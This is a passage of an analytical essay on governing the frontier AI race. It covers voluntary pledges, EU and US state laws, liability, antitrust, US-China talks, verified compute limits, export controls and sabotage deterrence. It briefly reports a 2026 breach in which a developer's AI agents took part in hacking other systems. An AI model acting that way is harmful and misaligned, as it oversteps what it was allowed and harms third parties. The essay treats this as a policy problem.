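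The Accord also leaves each company to choose its own auditor and tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The terms do not limit how fast companies develop AI, which is why the Accord has so little effect in Gan's model.

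A company's public pledge can acquire legal force indirectly, even if it is voluntary. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, so a company that advertises controls it doesn't have can be sued for the false statement. California is now trying this against OpenAI. Lawyers may respond by advising companies to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. Critics say such pledges are worthless because nobody can enforce them, and the abandoned promises to pause support that view.

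### What the binding laws require

The European Union's AI Act and the laws of several American states already bind frontier developers.

| | Whom it binds | Main duties | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with stricter duties for the most powerful | Test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
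| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

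The European rules are the strictest of the three. The stricter duties normally apply to a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that the leading developers passed several years ago. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, restrict it or order it off the market. A developer that rushes out an unsafe model therefore risks losing its European sales. But the duties apply mainly to models on the European market. They may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

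SB 53 lets each company decide what goes in its safety framework, but the state can punish a company that doesn't follow its own framework. A developer can still lower its standard if it publishes the change and explains it within 30 days. A clause like OpenAI's, which allows weaker safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous system, would therefore be lawful as long as OpenAI followed it. Having to disclose such changes may slow a race to the bottom, but SB 53 doesn't forbid one.

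Unlike the European rules, SB 53 covers models before release, because large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But its penalties are tiny. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European maximum, calculated on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, would be about $138 million, and it rises with revenue. That amount could pay for a good deal of testing, whereas a company could treat California's fine as a minor expense. Bad publicity or a court order would probably deter the company more than the fine.

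SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit. A developer has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but may report that it used none. Illinois has since adopted its own law, SB 315, and California added an audit law in 2026. If every developer had to spend the same three weeks on an audit, none could gain time on its rivals by skipping it. Such a rule can remove one reason to be less careful without slowing the race very much.

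### Washington against the states

The technology industry has long wanted one national rule instead of separate state rules. Developers release the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say. This is a reasonable argument for a national rule, though it is less pressing while New York's law stays close to California's.

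Opponents of state AI laws first tried to remove them without replacing them. After the Senate struck out the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, Trump signed an order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order couldn't override state laws itself, because that requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. The White House (2026) then proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which has no legal force itself but asks Congress to override burdensome state laws.

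Federal review of new models is optional. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers submit their most capable models for examination before release, according to PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reported. If Congress overrode the state laws and left only this review and the Accord, no American law written for frontier AI would require developers to do anything about safety.

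Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that Congress should override state rules on frontier safety only with a law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes, and should leave the states free to regulate matters such as child safety. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei repeated in November that he opposes a broad override of state rules.

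Federal officials have one coercive tool, and they have used it more forcefully than any state. According to Fortune (2026), they used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These restrictions reduce the reward for finishing first, because a developer can't sell what it has built. But Fortune describes a process with few rules and little transparency. A developer that can't predict which models officials will block doesn't know what safety work would prevent a block, and may spend the money on lobbying instead.

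### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause but lets them decide how to avoid it, so regulators don't have to know which tests work. Liability can also give a developer a reason to delay a release. If releasing a model a month early earns $100 million but adds $150 million to the damages the developer expects to pay, it would save money by waiting.

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition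 Law. Both legal grounds are much older than any law on frontier AI. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" and says the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 known incidents. The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Giving up those profits would reduce the financial reward for speed. OpenAI replies that it has investigated the incident openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and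 a court will have to decide whether haste caused the breach.

Ordinary damages would not have deterred OpenAI in July, because nobody was hurt and the economic cost was small. The breach mattered mainly as a warning of what a more capable system might do. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an accident could easily have been far worse, so that a developer pays for the harm it caused and part of the risk it took. Judges would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, and specialists disagree about that.

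Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $15 billion, and nobody could collect anything if the disaster destroyed the courts. Compulsory insurance would make a reckless developer pay higher premiums before anything went wrong, but insurers need past losses to set a price. Liability is therefore better suited to hacked companies and injured customers than to the shared catastrophes that are the main subject of the formal models.

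### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

A company can legally slow its AI development on its own, but agreeing with a competitor to slow down may break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and judges usually treat agreements between rivals to limit production as illegal, whatever the motive. An agreement to release fewer models, or to release them later, looks a lot like an agreement to limit production. Companies can be fined $100 million, their managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can claim three times their losses.

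Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In the 1970s, an American society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978. The Court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a group of competitors could not defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making almost the same argument.

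Courts have reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the companies had a legitimate reason to discuss technical standards, but the authorities objected to an understanding that none of them would do better. AI developers that met to set a minimum safety standard could similarly agree not to exceed it.

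Making the offer in public does not remove the legal risk either. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest how its main rival could end a price war. Amodei's essay is different because it asks for government support, but a chief executive who publicly offered to wait until a specific month if rivals did the same would run a legal risk.

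Developers can usually cooperate lawfully by sharing incident reports, describing attacks on their models and helping write safety tests, since none of this limits how much they sell. The standards meetings promised in the Accord could be limited to this kind of work. But Trump's signature doesn't exempt the companies from the Sherman Act, so they could not use those meetings to agree on a pace of development without legal risk.

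Congress could exempt agreements between AI developers from antitrust law if officials approved them. The Defense Production Act already contains a narrow exemption, which protects companies that carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision for national defence. In 2020 the government used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But developers could still refuse to join an agreement, and those that did join might use their meetings to keep prices up or hold back a newcomer.

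A mandated limit avoids both problems. If a law bars any developer from training a model above a certain size until it has passed certain tests, the companies don't need to agree on anything, because each must obey or face a penalty. This kind of common rule also lowers the risk most in Gan's model. But the government has to choose the limit and revise it as the technology changes, and legislatures are slow at both.

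### Who gains from a slower race

Rules can protect leading companies from smaller competitors. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Existing laws mostly avoid this by exempting small companies. But exemptions based on revenue create a different problem, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a very capable model and still escape most of the duties in SB 53.

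The objection is more serious when applied to a limit on pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He thinks governments should decide the pace, not the leading company. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a struggling competitor might object to preserving that advantage.

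Whether a limit protects the leader depends on what it limits. If the leader scores 100 on a capability index and its nearest rival scores 80, a rule that lets every company improve by 10 points a year keeps them 20 points apart while it lasts. A rule that stops everyone at 100 until safety tests catch up lets the rival reach the leader's level in the meantime. This second rule resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader has to let the follower catch up. Critics would have good reason to suspect the motives of a leader that supported only the first rule. The second rule has a drawback too, because several companies would then be tied at the frontier, and close competitors are the most tempted to cut back on safety once the limit rises.

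The Trump administration's main objection is that a slowdown would help China. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is a weak objection to rules about care. An audit that takes three weeks uses up less than a fifth of a four-month lead, and developers can do much of the work while training continues. The European rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

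The objection is much stronger against a real slowdown, because Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, three to six times that four-month lead. He knows this, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop its companies from copying American models. Nobody knows how much Chinese developers would slow down if they had less to copy, so a long American slowdown without Chinese participation would be risky.

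Delay also harms people AI would have helped. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8.2 billion people now alive, a one-year delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about 0.8 points.

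Those thresholds are low compared with the risks in most of the models, and counting future generations would lower them further. But the comparison assumes that developers and governments would use the extra year to make AI safer. A year in which safety researchers learned nothing would lead to just as many deaths without saving anyone. Fewer people would die if the limit applied only to new AI models, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using those already on sale.

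## Agreements and restraints between countries

An American law could slow every developer in the United States but none in China. Governments and researchers have proposed four ways around this problem.

| Approach | What it asks of the United States | What it asks of China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and an incident line | Warn China about dangerous AI accidents | Warn the United States about the same |
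| A verified limit on training | Stop while it is ahead, and admit inspectors | Stop while it is behind, and admit inspectors |
| Chip export controls | Give up sales and catch smugglers | Manage without the best chips, whether it agrees or not |
| Threatened sabotage | Leave its own AI projects open to attack | The same |

### Talking about accidents

The two governments have adopted only the first approach as official joint policy. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the two statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are otherwise nearly the same. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on "risks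 and benefits", to meet again in or by November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean the talks are about AI that far surpasses people.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of AI talks in September, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Both men also run the trade talks, so they meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt their work on AI. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese commentators wanted to settle definitions first. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from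 an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two sides agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report and how quickly.

United Daily News reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did, and no result was public by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government put the new agreement in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control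 but names no limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

A line for reporting AI incidents is more practical, because neither the United States nor China gains from a misunderstanding about a runaway program. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says an obvious reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on, and employ technical staff to handle them. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to report these incidents, though California requires reports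 to the state.

The Hugging Face breach shows why domestic reporting matters. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not recognise until 20 July that its own agents had taken part. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government would have had nothing to tell China for a week. A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His refusal is a good reason to practise in calm periods, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends.

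A hotline for AI incidents could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but even a perfect one would leave both countries free to race, because it wouldn't change the reward for developing advanced AI first.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Other proposals would restrict the race itself. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never permit. It left the details to governments. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed banning any training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times the estimated figure for GPT-4.

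A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much stricter. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of GPT-4's, and monitor those above 10²². The United States and China would lead the agreement, and every frontier developer would have to stop training new models at anything near the present scale. Amodei's 2026 proposal for an international agreement gives no numerical limit.

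An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. A run of 10²⁴ calculations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, which means 1,000 chips for 29 days or 16 chips for five years. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 such chips without supervision. To check the rest, inspectors would work roughly as follows:

1. Count the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could compare factory records with sales.
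2. Gather the chips in declared data centres, where inspectors can check serial numbers and seals.
3. Search for undeclared sites with satellite photographs, electricity records and tips from employees. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, so it is hard to hide.
4. Check what the declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training, and the developer keeps a log of the whole run. Inspectors then repeat short stretches of the run to see whether the log is true.
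5. Report a violation early enough for the other country to respond.

Random checks reduce the work required for the fourth step. If a developer secretly uses 1 percent of its declared chips for a banned run, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one chip used for that run. This is true whether the developer has 100,000 chips or a million.

Neither country would let the other's inspectors copy its models, so the inspectors would have to repeat the calculations on machines that both countries trusted. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. If one layer fails, another may still detect a violation. But the researchers warn that many of the necessary devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against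 a serious attempt to defeat them.

### What a country could hide

Electricity records expose big sites much better than small ones. A thousand H100 chips need only about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many hospitals and factories. A country could also hide chips that it obtained before the count began. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

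If China hid 1,400 of these, it could reach MIRI's limit in about three weeks, but it would need 14 months to match the training of GPT-4 and far longer to match the largest models of 2026. A country could therefore easily exceed a very low limit by a little, but would find it hard to exceed it by enough to be dangerous. Aguirre's limit leaves a smaller margin, because legal models would already be close to the frontier.

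China has at least as much reason as the United States to worry that the other side will cheat on an agreement. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75 percent of the computing power in their data was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. If each country hid the same small fraction of its chips, the United States would have about five times as much hidden computing power as China.

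A limit on training also leaves existing models in place. Developers could still run them on thousands of problems at once, including how to build a better model with less compute. MIRI would therefore restrict some AI research as well. This is far harder to check than a data centre, where inspectors can count the chips, because researchers can keep their ideas to themselves.

### Better algorithms weaken the limit

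Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve as much in three years as one of 2.3 × 10²⁵ does now, so a limit set at a twentieth of GPT-4's compute would by then allow a model about as good as GPT-4.

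Governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate. After three years, the limit would be about 4.4 × 10²², which 16 H100s could reach in 80 days. Groups of 16 chips, which MIRI's draft leaves unsupervised, would no longer be harmless, so inspectors would have to track increasingly small groups in more places.

This may be too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that save a lot of compute only in very large models. Small models had improved much more slowly. A treaty limiting compute would also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need compute to test them. But AI systems that did research by themselves could speed up the search again. A compute limit therefore seems more likely to gain some years than to work permanently.

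### When inspectors counted missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1987, when they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union was giving up the SS-20 but keeping the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. American satellites couldn't reliably show which of the two was leaving the factory.

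The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American inspectors live outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check that it wasn't shipping banned SS-20s. They could measure any vehicle leaving the factory that was big enough to carry an SS-20, and scan its contents with an imaging machine. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. Neither group needed to see how the other side designed its missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Without the inspectors, the Americans would have had to either trust the Soviet Union or demand that it also give up the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and which it was very unlikely to abandon.

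Countries could station inspectors at the gates of chip factories too. But counting chips would be only a first step, because most AI chips serve ordinary customers, whereas the SS-20 missile had only one use. AI models are also harder to keep in one place than missiles, because someone can copy a finished model to another country in minutes.

The biggest difference is how much a country could gain by cheating. Both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear warheads, so a few hidden SS-20s would have changed little. In Abraham and colleagues' example of a prisoner's dilemma, a country that accelerates alone gets a payoff of 7, instead of the 6 it gets if both countries hold back. If its rival finds out in time to accelerate too, it gets only 5, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 50 percent. If undetected cheating were worth 20, because it let the winner dominate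 the other country, the chance of detection would have to exceed 93 percent. People who believe that a small lead in AI will be decisive therefore need much better inspections than people who don't.

The missile treaty also shows what can happen after inspections end, as they did on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty.

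### Why China might refuse to slow down

Good inspections wouldn't persuade China to accept a limit it considered unfair. Amodei would leave negotiations with China until last and keep advanced chips from it in the meantime. China's government may see this as an offer to discuss the rules once China has fallen further behind.

China's foreign ministry objects to arrangements of this kind. On 16 November, a journalist asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. According to China News Service, she answered that AI was the common property of humanity, and that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive groups. She was criticising the supply-chain agreement, but her objection also applies to Amodei's plan.

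In 1963, China denounced the treaty banning most nuclear tests as a fraud because the countries proposing it already had the bomb. It tested its own the next year, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. The Chinese government might object to an AI freeze on similar grounds, especially if the freeze preserved the American lead. A limit that let China catch up first would be easier for China to accept, but much harder for the United States.

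China's proposals are mostly about access and participation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing AI according to its risk and for giving poorer countries a larger role. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. After the September summit, a foreign-ministry spokesman again said that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. None of these proposals would limit how fast Chinese companies train larger models.

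The American government is no closer to accepting a limit. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The two governments disagree about the UN, and neither has proposed a limit. They might find it easier to agree on what precautions developers must take than on how fast developers may move. Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin in November that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both already have some rules or voluntary tests of this kind, and a common minimum wouldn't require China to stop trying to catch up.

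### Keeping chips from China

The United States can impose export controls without China's consent. In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month, the administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

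The United States has a large lead in AI hardware. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports export controls on chips, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027. Yet China's best open models seem to trail by only about four months.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese companies have used smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips they bought before the rules tightened. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which impressed American developers at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. Chinese companies can also train their models on American models' answers. And a shortage of compute may affect a country's best model less than it affects how many customers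 its companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

The export controls on advanced chips seem to hurt Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on these chips, not money. But nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls, so its four-month lag could mean that they failed or that they prevented China from taking the lead.

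The US government has also repeatedly changed its policy on selling chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, and in July it allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne, but that Chinese customers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

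On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The article also reports that Trump might allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. A US lead that depends on this policy is as hard for American safety researchers to plan around as it is for Chinese companies.

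Critics say that the controls provoke the race they are supposed to help the United States win, because trying to hold China back gives Chinese leaders less reason to believe that the United States would ever slow down, and more reason to build their own chip industry. The slow sales of the H200 fit this argument. So does Beijing's threat of countermeasures in response to the November rules, which The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals that American manufacturers need.

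But China set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in 2015, years before the controls. The controls probably sped up an existing policy. There is also little sign that they pushed China into a crash programme for superintelligence, which would be the more dangerous reaction.

Export controls have mixed effects on a future treaty. They keep the number of advanced chips in China small, which makes the chips easier to count, and they let the United States offer China better chips in return for inspections, a deal like the one Stafford and Trager model. But for chips made in factories that China builds for itself, inspectors would depend on Chinese records instead of TSMC's. China also has less reason to accept such a deal as its own chips improve.

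### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If China neither agrees to a limit nor runs out of chips, the United States could threaten to sabotage China's most dangerous AI projects, and China could make the same threat in return. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that major powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain complete dominance through AI, so neither side would expect to gain by trying. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

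A state could begin with spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the centre. To keep the threat credible, both states would have to leave their data centres vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making each state's projects more visible to the other. They present this strategy as an alternative to a Manhattan Project for AI, which they think would invite such an attack.

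The comparison between MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) and nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A nuclear state can retaliate after an attack, but a state relying on MAIM has to strike before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it often won't know, because a breakthrough could come from a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect.

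False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects and one of them is a real bid for dominance. If analysts recognise the real one 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuse each of the others 10 percent of the time, they will make an average of 0.9 correct accusations and 1.9 false ones, so only about a third of their accusations will be correct.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja suggest watching for AI that does AI research by itself. But developers such as Anthropic are automating this research gradually. If China treated automated research as the trigger, it would have to decide whether to attack a publicly traded American company, and at what percentage of automation.

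Past sabotage has mostly caused delays. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A developer could recover from a corrupted training run even faster by restarting from a saved copy. Destroying the data centre would cause a longer delay, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons and could retaliate. If Fearon is right that AI won't undo nuclear deterrence, a threat to bomb Chinese data centres is hard to believe, because the attacker would risk nuclear war to prevent a Chinese advance in AI that it could survive.

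MAIM also conflicts with other safety measures. Better security at AI companies would keep models away from thieves and terrorists, but it would also keep out the spies and saboteurs MAIM relies on. A state that expected an attack would also have good reason to scatter its chips among small, hidden sites, where treaty inspectors couldn't find them either.

The threat would be safest if each state told the other in advance which projects it would attack, and then let the other see that it had no such projects itself. That would require regular talks and inspections, which are much of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary. The new US–China dialogue would be an obvious place to start, but the agenda Bessent has described covers accidents and testing and leaves out the projects that either country would go to war over.
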